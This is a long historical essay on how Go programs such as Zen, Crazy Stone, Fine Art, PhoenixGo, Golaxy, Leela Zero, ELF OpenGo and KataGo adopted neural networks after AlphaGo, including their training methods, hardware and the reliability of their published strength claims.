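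Zen's step from 8 to 9 dan is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reached 9 dan on a second account. According to yoyoma, this account ran the same software and hardware as the first but accepted games with at most three handicap stones instead of four, so part of the difference may come from the choice of opponents. The games were also fast, at about 15 seconds a move, and nobody knew how hard the humans were trying. However, KGS ranks stop at 9 dan, and Zen's rating graph was already above where 10 dan would have been. In DeepMind's 2015 tests, the value network improved AlphaGo by about two KGS ranks. A similar gain would fit Zen's results, but the graphics cards may have contributed too.

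Progress then slowed. In late September Ojima's team tested version 12.5 against 12.4 on CGOS, a server where programs play each other, and after about 400 games 12.5 was only slightly ahead. In November, running on 44 processor cores and four newer Titan X cards, Zen lost a match 2–1 to Cho Chikun. Michael Redmond, an American 9p, commented on the last game in the American Go E-Journal's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen 2-1; Michael Redmond’s Commentary* (2016). He thought Zen was approaching the level of that March's AlphaGo. He also recognised patterns that Zen had been playing for years and concluded that it had kept its own style rather than becoming a copy of AlphaGo.

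### A value network trained for the wrong rules

In March 2017 Zen entered a tournament in Japan against three leading professionals and won one of its three games. The two defeats prompted Kato to speak more openly than usual about how the program worked.

In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, Morawiecki (2017) pointed out that late in the first game Zen had shown an 84% chance of winning when it was already two or three points behind. Kato answered that the team had trained its value network for Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5, while the tournament used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. The team had known about the error but put off correcting it because the fix was "not so easy" and a game close enough for it to matter seemed unlikely.

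Changing the komi would have been trivial in the Zen of 2015, because a playout ends with a count of the score and the programmer only has to change the number added for White. But a value network has learned from games whose winners depended on one particular komi. Others on the list suggested giving the network the komi as an extra input, or several outputs for different values. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, replied that training was easy, since it only meant letting a computer run for two to four weeks, but that it was hard to find enough games for each komi.

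For the second game the team configured Zen to assume a komi of 5.5, and Kato thought this had worked. Zen lost anyway, after a series of strange moves near the end. Kato tentatively concluded that the value network had misclassified some of Zen's own stones as being in seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. The playouts, which Zen still used, did not correct the error because capturing the stones took too many accurate moves. When Kato had Zen search the critical position from scratch for two minutes, it chose a normal move. During the game it had built a much larger search tree, and he suspected that it had found a long path to the false seki and played towards it. More searching can make a program play worse if its moves can lead to positions that it evaluates wrongly.

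When Morawiecki asked when he could buy this version, Kato said it depended entirely on Mynavi. Earlier, in May 2016, a forum user had reported that the team had announced a new edition for June. Kato expected the tournament version to be about one stone weaker on a gaming PC with a single graphics card, and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. By that estimate, most of Zen's new strength came from its weights, and a customer could have had that strength without Dwango's server.

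Dwango ended its matches a year later. Its *囲碁電王戦 FINAL 対局ルール* lists DeepZenGo's scheduled games against Mi Yuting in Beijing on 24 March 2018, Park Jeonghwan in Seoul on 1 April and Cho Chikun in Tokyo on 7 April, again under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. "FINAL" refers to the match series. No closing statement for the project has turned up, so April 2018 is the best available date for the end of its public work.

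### Crazy Stone learns from self-play

Coulom took up DeepMind's later method on his own. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) describes Crazy Zero, Coulom's framework for training programs by self-play, which he had applied to Go, chess, shogi, Othello and several other games. Cazenave writes that Crazy Zero reached superhuman level at Go with limited hardware, but reports no match results or ratings for it.

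Two changes made this practical. Crazy Zero played many training games at once, so that a graphics card could evaluate a large batch of positions together. Its network also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end. A finished game normally gives a value network one training target, the winner, but predicting ownership provides 361, one for each point. Cazenave says this increased the speed of learning considerably. Álvaro had already tried to predict ownership in early 2016 and got poor results, which he attributed to his data, but self-play could supply better games.

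Coulom never wrote up the method. In the mailing-list thread *Training an AlphaGo Zero-like algorithm with limited hardware on 7x7 boards* (2020), he said that his ideas were very similar to those of David Wu, the developer of KataGo. He liked to test them on small boards because a network could become strong there from scratch in a day, and what worked on small boards usually worked on large ones too. A few months later, in *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9* (2020), he announced a network for the 9 by 9 board that ran on one graphics card. It had 20 residual blocks of 256 filters, the same size as the AlphaGo Zero network that DeepMind had trained for three days.

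The commercial range changed more slowly. Coulom's page *Crazy Stone* lists one Windows edition, *Saikyou no Igo Zero* ("the strongest Go, Zero"). The name suggests a network trained by self-play, but Coulom doesn't say there how he trained it. The phone editions still carry the older Deep Learning name. Unbalance advertises the top level of its Deep Learning app as 5 dan on KGS, two ranks below what Coulom had measured on a four-core PC.

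### What the established developers gained from their head start

A mature search was an advantage at first. In the March 2016 tournament, Facebook's program DarkForest had a policy network but lost to both Zen and Crazy Stone. Its main developer, Yuandong Tian, was working almost alone and had started from scratch the year before. Two games are limited evidence, though. The advantage also didn't carry over to the value network, because building one required training games and experience with deep learning.

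This step may not have required a company's money. Coulom reportedly put AlphaGo's hardware at a million dollars and warned that the true cost was higher, because the paper described only the experiments that had worked. Yet according to a dataset record at TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, four GTX 980 Ti cards could produce 30 million self-play games in about three weeks. DeepMind used that many games for its first value network, and four such cards cost a few thousand dollars. A determined hobbyist could have paid for one run, but paying for the failed runs as well and learning to program the cards would have been harder. Coulom's trouble with graphics cards suggests that Dwango's specialist may have been worth as much to Zen as the company's server.

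The developers' statements don't show how much each contribution mattered. Neither team published a test that removed one part at a time, or gave the size of its 2016 networks or the number of games used to train them. Ojima and Kato added a value network six months after Dwango began supporting them, but nobody knows how long they would have taken alone. Both teams also had a product to sell. Their remarks are good evidence of what they built, especially when they were explaining a defeat, but much poorer evidence of how strong it was. Coulom's later work shows that one programmer could eventually succeed without a sponsor like Dwango, but by then he had the AlphaGo Zero paper to work from. Cazenave's description dates Coulom's success only to sometime before the end of 2020.

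## How Fine Art, PhoenixGo and Golaxy were built

Zen and Crazy Stone were about ten years old when their developers added neural networks, but the leading Chinese programs had no such history. Fine Art and PhoenixGo came from two separate teams at Tencent, which runs WeChat, and Golaxy came from a small firm in Beijing. Most of the evidence about how these teams worked comes from interviews and company statements. Outsiders could check a claim about a program only if it played in public or its developers released it.

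### Fine Art's first fourteen months

Liu Yongsheng, who led the Fine Art team, described its history to the technology news site Synced in March 2017. On 28 January 2016, when news of DeepMind's paper reached China, the Tencent vice-president Yao Xing messaged him to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested starting with chess if he didn't. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted more time for research, but he promised a demo within a month.

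| Date | Event | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demo, about amateur 5 kyu | Tencent only |
| End of March | Formal project with its own team, under the name WeiGo | Tencent only |
| End of June | Stronger than amateur 6 dan | Tencent only |
| 23 August | First win over a professional | Players on Tencent's Go server, who saw a pseudonym |
| 1 November | First games under the name Fine Art | Players on the server |
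| 2 November | First win over a world champion, Jiang Weijie | Players on the server |
| From 14 February 2017 | About 90% wins against national and world champions | Players saw the games, but Tencent calculated the average |
| 19 March 2017 | Victory in the UEC Cup, a tournament for programs in Tokyo | Everyone |

Tencent is the only source for the program's fastest period of improvement. Liu's team says it rose ten amateur ranks, from 5 kyu to 6 dan, in under four months. That is plausible, because the Nature paper described a network that anyone could train on human games and that plays at a respectable level even without search. The claims from August onwards are easier to believe, because the program was then playing against strong players.

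DeepMind's paper started the work, since Yao proposed the program six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol and the demo was running five days before the first game. Tencent set up the formal project only after AlphaGo had won, so the match may have helped Liu get a full team. TechNode's *Tencent's Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017) describes Tencent's AI Lab, the team's home, as less than a year old in March 2017, so the demo may be older than the lab.

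Sources disagree on Fine Art's record on Tencent's server. Synced counts 534 games up to 9 March 2017, with 406 wins and 128 losses. In the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, gamesorry drew on a Chinese report from Tencent and gave 388 wins and 121 losses up to 18 March, which is 25 fewer games despite the later date. One count may include games played under pseudonyms and the other not, but neither source explains the difference. Both records give a win rate of 76%, averaged over months in which the program was still improving.

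### What Tencent disclosed about Fine Art

Thirteen people worked on Fine Art, about half of them on the algorithm and half on putting it to use. Liu said that some of them loved Go and others knew nothing about it. He also said that the overall design "more or less follows" the one in DeepMind's Nature paper, with a policy network, a value network, Monte Carlo tree search, and training on both human games and self-play.

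Liu claimed one main advance on that paper, a more accurate value network. He said his team had found ways to generate better self-play games to train it, and that as a result Fine Art handled capturing races much better than many other programs. DeepMind had made a similar-sounding improvement to AlphaGo Lee by having the complete program, with search, play the training games, but it did not publish that until seven months after Liu's interview. Liu did not say what his team's methods were, so they may have found the same one independently or a different one. Tencent published no test comparing the two value networks.

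Liu also gave few details about hardware. He said Fine Art had a single-machine version and a distributed version of similar strength, and that the distributed one used fewer resources than DeepMind had published. DeepMind's distributed version was so large that Fine Art's could still have been very large. The comparison also covers only the hardware for playing; for training, Liu mentioned Tencent's cloud but gave no quantity. Forum users looking for more found only a machine-translated tweet about ten billion yen, which the person who shared it ended with a question mark.

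In Liu's account, Fine Art's developers needed strong human players because once a program beats everyone on its own team, the team can no longer see what it does badly. Tencent owned Fox Go, one of China's largest Go servers, where Fine Art played more than 100 well-known players, including Ke Jie. The company also hired Luo Xihe, a 9-dan professional, as a training partner. According to Liu, nobody wrote rules for the program. Instead, top players reviewed its games, found the problems and helped work out their causes. By this account, the team learned more from the program's 128 losses than from its 406 wins.

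Yao said Tencent would publish its innovations and details of its data as academic papers, and Liu repeated the promise. No paper with those details has turned up in the nine years since. Other developers could study Fine Art's games, but they could not check Tencent's claims about its value network.

China's national team adopted Fine Art for training in April 2018. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that an internal notice in March 2026 announced the end of the AI Lab, the program's original home, and the transfer of some of its staff to the team that builds Tencent's large language models. The article does not mention Fine Art, and it is unclear what happened to the program after the reorganisation.

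### PhoenixGo and the idle servers of WeChat

Tencent's second program, PhoenixGo, began as a side project of a few engineers who were developing WeChat's machine translation engine (李 and 路, *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*, 2018). Six people signed the code. In Bonobo's forum thread *Another Go AI Opensourced* (2018), a regular contributor called Uberdude wrote that he believed the Fine Art and PhoenixGo teams had worked independently. The programs' different methods fit that view, though he was not speaking for Tencent.

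PhoenixGo's engineers followed the AlphaGo Zero paper, so they needed millions of self-play games. WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* explains that WeChat's resource-scheduling group had built a platform for running machine learning on idle servers, and PhoenixGo used thousands of them. These were ordinary CPU servers that Tencent had already paid for to run WeChat. CPUs evaluate a neural network much more slowly than GPUs do, but that matters less for self-play, because a slow machine can finish a game in its spare hours without holding up the others.

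At the end of January 2018, just over three months after DeepMind's paper came out, PhoenixGo started playing on Fox as BensonDarr. The team reports that it had won more than 200 games in a row by the end of April. PhoenixGo's opponents were top professionals, other programs and enthusiasts, so the streak is less impressive than Master's sixty wins against professionals. PhoenixGo also won a tournament for programs in Fuzhou in April.

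On 11 May 2018, after a week of tidying the code, the team released PhoenixGo on GitHub. The release contained the complete playing engine and a trained network of 20 blocks, as deep as the network in DeepMind's three-day run. The team said it could play at professional level on one GPU and at superhuman level on several. The team's own test account on Fox ran on a single Tesla P40, a data-centre card that the team compares to the GTX 1080 Ti gaming card. Anyone with a suitable computer could test these claims, unlike Liu's claims about Fine Art.

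Users had to compile the first version of Tencent's *PhoenixGo* (2018) on Linux, and Macs could run it only on their CPUs. The project later added ready-made packages for Windows and macOS, and its instructions include sample settings for 32 and 256 GPUs spread over several machines.

The team did not release the training code because, it said, the code depended too closely on Tencent's internal cloud platform. That reason is credible, but without the code outsiders cannot see the "innovations" in training efficiency that 李 and 路 mention. Players received a strong program, but developers who wanted to train a better one still had to write the self-play system.

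The engineers thanked DeepMind for publishing the paper, which they said had allowed a team without Go expertise to build the program. A repository record from April 2025 shows that the code was last changed on 11 March 2019, ten months after the release. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, still lists the trained network as available, but its software list may be out of date, since it also says Leela Zero has no trained weights.

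### When Golaxy began

*Golaxy Brief Introduction*, a statement on behalf of the developer, Beijing Thinker Technology, dates the program's preliminary development to April 2018. If that date were right, Golaxy would have beaten Ke Jie, on 27 April, less than four weeks after its development began. (A different Chinese company called GoLaxy, the subject of The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.)

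The same statement gives a reason for doubt, because Golaxy had already won 28 of 30 games against professionals, taking White without komi, before it played Ke Jie. Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) dates Golaxy's launch to 12 April. The program must already have been very strong at launch to win 28 such games in the next two weeks.

Golaxy's developer, Jin Xing, gave a fuller history in a May 2019 interview. A user called 0714952377 posted a translation as *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*. Its introduction traces Golaxy back to Shensuanzi ("Abacus"), a Go program from Tsinghua University that Jin's company took over. Jin had studied computer science at Tsinghua and worked on deep learning since 2012, at one point for Tencent. He left his job in 2017 and founded the company in January 2018.

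Jin's training figures also count against a start in April. In 2019 Golaxy was playing 10,000 to 20,000 self-play games a day. Even at the higher rate, it could have played only about half a million between 1 April and the game with Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, or about 2.4 million games at a steady pace. Golaxy may have learned more from each game, or started from human games, but the simplest explanation is that April 2018 was the month of the launch. Neither the company in its statement nor Jin in the interview said how much of Shensuanzi's code or training survived in Golaxy.

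### Points as well as winning chances

A program trained only to win gives away points when it is far ahead, because a half-point win counts as much as a twenty-point win. When it is far behind, it rates every move as having almost the same low chance of winning, so it may start to play nonsense. Jin wanted Golaxy to avoid both problems.

In *Jinxing's Interview*, a later interview with ameyapimpley98, Jin said he thought that if AlphaGo's two outputs, policy and value, were good, four might be better, so he added one for the score and one for area. Golaxy uses both points and winning chances to choose a move, and shows both to the user. At the start of an even game in 2019, it estimated that Black had a 42% chance of winning and was 1.6 points behind.

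The European professional Kachanovskyi (2018), in *European Championship 2018 final game (Pavol vs Ilya)*, showed how Golaxy's score estimates add to a game review. Golaxy estimated that Black's mistake at move 45 turned an even game into a 6.5-point deficit. Much later, when White was already losing by 11 points, another mistake widened the gap to 17. A student can learn from that second mistake, but a graph of winning chances would barely show it, because Black was almost certain to win either way.

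Jin called the area and score networks original and said that Golaxy improved considerably after his team added them, but no test of the improvement has been published. The claim of originality is also doubtful, at least for the area network. Its name suggests that it predicts who will own each point, which Álvaro had tried in early 2016 and Coulom used in Crazy Zero.

Golaxy could also handle different values of komi and different board sizes. Its developers used transfer learning, which means further training a network that already plays well for the new conditions. This takes far fewer games than starting again, which eases the problem Pascutto had raised when Zen's team discussed its komi error. Jin described a game in Japan in March 2019 that might have gone wrong for the same reason as Zen's. Golaxy and its human partner, playing Black, finished seven points ahead before komi, enough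 to win under the tournament's rules. A program that assumed a komi of 7.5 would have calculated that it was losing by half a point and might have played desperate, risky moves. Golaxy estimated its chance of winning at 99%. It had also played a variant on a 17 by 17 board, with four stones placed at random before the first move.

### A few dozen GPUs

Jin said that his self-play games ran on only "a few dozen GPUs", which is plausible given his other numbers. Each game took one to two hours and he ran 10,000 to 20,000 a day, so between about 400 and 1,700 were in progress at any moment. If he had 40 GPUs, each would have been running about 10 to 40 games at once. Coulom's Crazy Zero also played many games at once on a GPU.

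DeepMind's three-day run produced about 1.6 million games a day, 80 to 160 times as many. Jin knew he could not compete on those terms. He estimated that a team with a tenth of DeepMind's computing would need 400 days to repeat a 40-day run, and concluded that a small company should change the algorithm instead of copying it. (He also attributed a figure of 2,000 TPUs to the AlphaGo Zero paper, which gives no such number.)

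NCF Group, a Beijing investment firm, funded Golaxy. In May 2019 Jin said that prize money was still Golaxy's only income and could not support the company. The two prizes in the company's statement for 2018 total 650,000 yuan. At the prices Jin quoted for a V100, a data-centre GPU of the time, that would buy 13 to 21 cards.

By then the company was offering an online version with opponents of different strengths, which it hoped to turn into a business. In the later interview, Jin said his team would keep working on Go for a long time and Golaxy would keep adding features for ordinary players. He doubted that opening the code would make the program stronger, because he thought progress in Go depended on a few core contributors. That interview is the latest evidence of his plans, and the program's position in 2026 is uncertain.

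### Other teams in East Asia

University researchers in Taiwan published more than any of these companies. I-Chen Wu led the CGI team at National Chiao Tung University, which had experience with several board games. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, which his group released in May 2017, describes a value network that estimates the chance of winning for many values of komi at once. Programmers discussing Zen's komi error had suggested a similar idea two months earlier. The paper made a method available to everyone while Tencent was still promising papers.

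Japan's GLOBIS-AQZ grew out of AQ, an independent program whose developer found powerful backers. Jin said in his 2019 interview that AQ had just announced support from a national research institute with 1,088 GPU servers, which he took as a sign that Japanese and Korean programs were gaining ground. The developers of BaduGi, a Korean program, had told him they also had several times as much computing power as before.

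The Shanghai start-up Tianrang and the South Korean games company NHN, which built HanDol, documented their results better than their methods. Like Tencent, NHN ran its own online Go service. Lee Sedol chose HanDol as the opponent for his farewell match in 2019.

These teams included large internet companies, a university group, a start-up and an independent programmer with institutional support. They varied in strength, and taking part in a tournament does not show that a program was superhuman. But all of them had DeepMind's papers. Jin said that every Go program stronger than the best humans drew on those papers, and that he had read both repeatedly.

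### What sped the companies up

Two Tencent teams make an unusually good comparison because they did nearly the same task using different papers. Fine Art's team worked from the 2016 paper and took just over a year to reach a steady 90% win rate against champions. PhoenixGo's team, made up of translation engineers, worked from the 2017 paper, and its program had a 200-game winning streak a little over six months after publication. Both teams had access to Tencent's computers and to players on Fox. The published method doesn't explain all of the difference, because PhoenixGo's team also had better software and two more years of public experience to draw on, and the two programs faced different opponents. However, PhoenixGo's team was smaller, worked on Go alongside another job and had no Go experts.

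Building these programs took skill in training neural networks and keeping hundreds or thousands of machines busy, rather than the kind of talent that had built Zen. Internet companies already employed people who did both. Much of the engineering behind a Go program is similar to that behind a translation engine. Jin, who was weaker than 10 kyu on Fox when he launched Golaxy, had learned these skills at large companies and took them to a small one.

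Spare computing power mainly saved time. PhoenixGo's engineers could start a training run on servers their employer already owned, which was much easier than persuading someone to buy thousands of processors for Go. A huge reserve was not essential, since Golaxy used far less hardware. But Golaxy's resources were modest only by DeepMind's standards. At Jin's prices, a few dozen data-centre GPUs would have cost more than a million yuan, too much for most hobbyists.

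Tencent owned Fox, a server full of strong players, which helped Fine Art more than PhoenixGo. In 2016 developers needed strong opponents to find mistakes in the value network, and Tencent could test a program anonymously against professionals at any time. Zen and Crazy Stone also tested on a public server, KGS, but their developers did not own it. PhoenixGo learned only from its own games, so Fox was mainly useful for measuring its progress. Golaxy had no server, but professionals still played 30 games against it in its first two weeks.

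Companies funded Go programs for the prestige. Yang's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* placed Fine Art in a race with the Chinese internet companies Baidu and Alibaba, at a time when the government was calling for advances in AI. The science magazine *科技导报* (2016) had already described AI companies investing heavily and using Go to prove their strength. One of them, NovuMind, announced a Go program on 7 March 2016, two days before AlphaGo's first game with Lee Sedol, and said it would challenge a world-class player within the year. Go also gave Golaxy, a small company, publicity it could hardly have bought. When Liu He, a Chinese vice-premier, visited an AI conference in Shanghai in September 2018, he stopped at Golaxy's stand, asked how its program differed from AlphaGo and played against it.

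## Open projects and their public training records

The open Go projects left better evidence of their programs' strength than Tencent did for Fine Art. Nobody outside Tencent can now check whether Fine Art was stronger than an amateur 6 dan in June 2016. Leela Zero, the largest of the early open projects, published a dated, numbered network each time its program passed a test, so anyone with a graphics card could download two networks and play them against each other, even years later. Early in 2019, Vargo did this in the forum thread *LZ's progression*, playing the newest network against the best one from a year before.

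### Open programs before AlphaGo Zero

Several open Go programs used neural networks before October 2017, but none was close to superhuman. Facebook had published the code of DarkForest, which lost to Zen and Crazy Stone in March 2016. Its developers, Tian and Zhu, reported that it held a 5-dan rank on KGS when it searched deeply. Independent developers in Japan wrote Ray and AQ.

The best comparison of these programs comes from a hobbyist. In December 2017 as0770, in *Engine Tournament*, ran leagues of free programs on a laptop with a weak graphics chip, allowing up to two hours a game. The top league had seven programs:

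- Leela, a free but closed program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, came first with 22 points out of 24.
- Rayon, a version of Ray, came second with 19.
- DarkForest came fifth with 7.
- Pachi, now with a network, came last with 4.

AQ then beat a newer version of Leela 12–4. Pachi had a 2 dan rank on KGS in 2015 without a neural network, so the programs above it probably played at strong amateur level or better. The ranking is rough because each pair played only four games, and the laptop held back the programs that depended most on their networks. as0770 limited DarkForest to 2,500 playouts a move.

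### One graphics card and 1,700 years

On 20 October 2017, two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Pascutto rebuilt its 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card. A self-play move needs 1,600 network evaluations. These took his card about 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind's hardware. DeepMind's longer run had produced 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves a game:

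29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years.

In *Zero performance*, a thread on the computer Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) estimated how long it would take to repeat DeepMind's 40-day training run if volunteers shared the work. He expected about ten volunteers, who would need 170 years, or with a lot of luck 80, who would need 20, but wrote, "I'd love to be wrong here." By the same arithmetic, the three-day run, which used fewer games and a network half as deep, would have taken his graphics card alone about 140 years.

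Álvaro suggested starting with a smaller network. Halving the blocks to 20 and the filters in each layer to 128 would cut the work by a factor of eight. Pascutto thought 400 simulations a move might be enough at first, which would cut it by another factor of four. He also pointed out that the project could keep all its games and use them later to train a bigger network.

Pascutto, a Belgian electronics engineer, published the first version of Leela Zero on 25 October, a week after DeepMind's announcement. He had last played Go more than ten years earlier. In the forum thread *Leela-zero project*, Isla (2017) quoted his plan for a public effort to repeat DeepMind's training. Pascutto told the Shanghai news site Shine that DeepMind's program was of little use to players, who had only a few of its games to study: "if the result is not widely available, what purpose does it serve?"

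Leela Zero's code followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely, with one correction. DeepMind's network had a single input plane for whose turn it was, which made it slightly easier for the network to detect the edge of the board when playing Black. A second plane removed this imbalance, according to Leela Zero's instructions. The code came without trained weights, so volunteers had to produce them.

### How a volunteer's game became a new network

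Volunteers began contributing games on 10 November 2017, according to Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. Five days later the project released AutoGTP, a client that ran in the background on a home computer. The training loop followed AlphaGo Zero's, but the games came from volunteers' computers:

1. AutoGTP fetched the best network so far from the project's server and used it to play a game against itself. It ran 1,600 simulations a move from December 2017 and 3,200 by mid-2018, with some randomness to vary the games.
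2. It uploaded the game, along with the search's visit proportions and the winner.
3. Pascutto's training program adjusted a copy of the network to fit recent games. In 2019 it used the latest 500,000.
4. The new candidate played a match against the best network so far.
5. If the candidate passed, the server sent it to all the clients, which used it for their next games.

DeepMind had tested each candidate network with 400 games. Pascutto calculated that his graphics card could train a candidate in about 4.5 hours but would need 8.5 days to test it this way. Leela Zero therefore used a sequential test, which checks the score as the games come in and stops once the answer is clear enough. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, a candidate replaced the best network when the test showed with 95% confidence that it could win 55% of its games, a lead of about 35 Elo points.

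The early games looked absurd. In *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (splee99), a spectator wondered whether the program could recognize that a group with one eye was dead. It could not, because it had only the rules. The scoring also left dead stones on the board, so the program had to learn to capture them. Some games ended almost at once, because if Black happened to pass at the start, White could pass too and win by the 7.5 points of komi.

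Leela Zero's code was open, so its mistakes were also public. Its *Releases* page lists a bug in the order of the network's inputs, fixed on 30 October, and a search bug that particularly weakened White, fixed on 7 December. Fine Art's developers must have had similar problems, but Liu mentions none in the interview with Synced.

as0770 also tested Leela Zero as it learned. The network of 3 December 2017 scored 7 out of 20 in the lowest of four leagues, among hobby programs. Four days later a newer network scored 12. The network of 1 January 2018 played two leagues higher and scored 19 out of 32, ahead of MoGo and Fuego, which had been among the best programs before neural networks. Against the same opponents, a Leela Zero network trained on human games had scored only 15. Self-play had overtaken it in less than eight weeks. By March, Leela Zero was beating Chinese professionals online, though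 it still made some amateurish mistakes.

### Larger networks and the end of the run

Pascutto had expected between 10 and 100 volunteers, but about 600 came. He still refused to start with DeepMind's 20-block network. In a copy of Leela Zero's FAQ, he explained that this network would take 13 times as much computation and probably learn more slowly at first. He thought it unwise to start with it before the system had been shown to work.

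In early 2018, Leela Zero's best network had 6 blocks of 128 filters. Versions with 10 blocks followed, and by 25 April the network promoted as best had 15 blocks of 192 filters. The project had also trained a stronger network with 20 blocks of 256 filters, but it could search fewer positions in the same time. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero* inferred that Pascutto promoted the 15-block network for this reason.

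The program got weaker when the project moved to 20 blocks in late July 2018. Network 157, the last with 15 blocks, beat network 167, with 20 blocks, 15–5 when Vargo gave them equal thinking time. The project soon moved on to 40 blocks, and network 207 beat network 157 by the same score. Twenty games are only a rough measure, but a difference of ten wins is unlikely to be chance. Tests like these revealed a setback that a company could easily have left out of its history.

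Pascutto released the last version of the Leela Zero code in April 2019. In December, *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?* (Sigaty, 2019) relayed Pascutto's announcement that the first training run was nearly over. Volunteers had played 500,000 games without producing a better network. Pascutto planned to close the server at the end of January unless one last change to the training settings helped. He said that the project had taken up a lot of his time and that he would not organise a second run.

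Three new networks passed the test within days. The server closed on 15 February 2021, more than a year after the planned date. By the summer of 2020 the project had about 21 million self-play games, judging by the numbering in a dataset that Cazenave used in experiments.

Leela Zero also tested DeepMind's published method. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that a replication without the original code is more convincing than one that reuses it, because it leaves no doubt that the method works. The best evidence that DeepMind's method works comes from the networks before May 2018. Later networks also trained on games from Facebook's ELF OpenGo, so they do not show what Leela Zero could have learned from its own games alone.

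### ELF OpenGo, Minigo and KataGo

Facebook released ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, with its code and a trained network. Facebook's researchers had started the project earlier that year. The program was undefeated against four leading professionals, and it beat Leela Zero's network of 25 April by 198 games to 2.

Facebook had first announced that score as 200–0. Leela Zero's developers pointed out that their program had received less thinking time than intended, and Facebook replayed the games. Tian and Zitnick (2018) published the correction the next day in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*. The mistake was easy to find because both programs were public, though it hardly changed the result.

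ELF OpenGo is usually said to have trained on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. The detailed figures that Facebook published are for a second network, released in February 2019. Tian and colleagues give its training time as nine days in one place and about 16 in another. The longer figure covers the whole run, but they took their final network from a point 86% of the way through. At a steady pace, that would be just under 14 days, which fits the usual figure. The first network's training is harder to account for. Anyone could test the network's strength, but its developers changed the code during training, so even they could not reproduce it.

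The second run shows how much a company's hardware helped. It produced about 20 million games with a 20-block network, which by Pascutto's method would have taken one GTX 1080 Ti almost 600 years. Facebook used about 88 GPU-years. Its data-centre cards were faster, and each played several games at once.

Google's Minigo was another open reimplementation. Tian and colleagues date it to 2018 and describe its strength as similar to Leela Zero's.

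KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, made this kind of training affordable for small groups. He reported that it overtook ELF's final network after 19 days, using about a fiftieth of ELF's GPU time. It ran on fewer than 30 GPUs, which a university group or a small company can rent. KataGo saved computation partly by searching most self-play moves only briefly, which produced more finished games for learning who wins. It also learned from extra targets, including who would own each point, as Crazy Zero did.

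| Project | Public from | Training resources | What was released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 25 October 2017 (code), 10 November 2017 (volunteer run) | about 500 volunteers a day in early 2018; about 21 million games by summer 2020 | code, networks, games |
| Minigo | 2018 | – | code, networks |
| ELF OpenGo, first network | 2 May 2018 | no figure in the announcement | code, one network |
| ELF OpenGo, second network | 13 February 2019 | 2,000 GPUs for self-play and 8 for training, about two weeks | code, networks, 20 million games |
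| KataGo, first version | 2019 | fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days | code, networks |
| KataGo, volunteer run | 28 November 2020 | 1,520 contributors and 106 million games by November 2026 | code, 958 networks, games |

KataGo is still improving. Its volunteer run, which continued from a training run that ended in June 2020, has produced more than three times as many games as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. In August 2026 the project began using transformers, the network design behind large language models, and its strongest network is now a transformer. KataGo's training site lists 62 contributors and about 408,000 new games for one week in mid-November 2026. One volunteer supplied 38% of those games.

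### Why self-play ratings rise too fast

Leela Zero's website graphed the program's progress in Elo ratings, but the graph is easy to misread. In the summer of 2018, chut noticed in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* that the program's rating was about 12,000, while AlphaGo Master's was below 5,000. The two scales have different starting points. DeepMind tied its ratings to games against people, while Leela Zero's started at zero for random play and added up the gains from one network to the next.

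Adding up these gains also exaggerated progress. A candidate exactly as strong as the current best network has about one chance in 39 of winning at least 55% of a 400-game match by luck. If it does, the project promotes it and the graph rises by about 35 points, although the program has not improved. The project tried many candidates, and unlucky ones did not lower the graph because the old network stayed in place. A sequential test can leave even more room for luck, because it may stop after a good start. One contributor to the thread thought that most networks promoted at 55% were really winning about 52% of games against their predecessors.

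ELF's first network made it possible to measure the exaggeration, because it never changed. Uberdude collected results from the project's own test matches:

| Test match in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Blocks | Rating on the project's graph | Games won against ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130 or 131 | 15 | 10,730 | 7% |
| 20 May | 141 | 15 | 11,185 | 10% |
| 29 July | 157 | 15 | 11,806 | 27.5% |
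| 30 July | 159 | 20 | 11,844 | 20.5% |
| 25 August | 172 | 20 | 12,236 | 30.3% |

Between 4 May and 30 July, Leela Zero gained 1,114 points on its own graph. Its results against ELF improved by about 232 points, so the graph exaggerated progress roughly fivefold. The graph also rose from 29 to 30 July, even though the switch to 20 blocks had made the program weaker. The factor of five applies to those three months and one opponent. Dividing the whole rating of 12,000 by five would be wrong, because early networks improved much faster and luck probably made up a smaller part of their gains.

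Besides luck, the graph could also keep rising without real improvement if training moved in a circle. For example, one network might beat a second and the second a third, while the third beats the first because it is better at ladders. Tian and colleagues found a related problem in their own run. Ratings rose almost steadily when they compared each network only with the one before it, but a method that compared all the networks showed the program getting worse for part of the run.

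The volunteers knew about this. In May 2018 dfan (2018), in *LZ's progression*, called the project's graph "far too optimistic", and in the same thread Sigaty dismissed it as "cute PR". He said a fair measurement would require new matches between networks far apart in the sequence. KataGo now runs such matches routinely. Its networks have played more than two million games against a variety of other versions solely to establish their ratings, though the project warns that the ratings may still be slightly too high because every opponent is another KataGo network.

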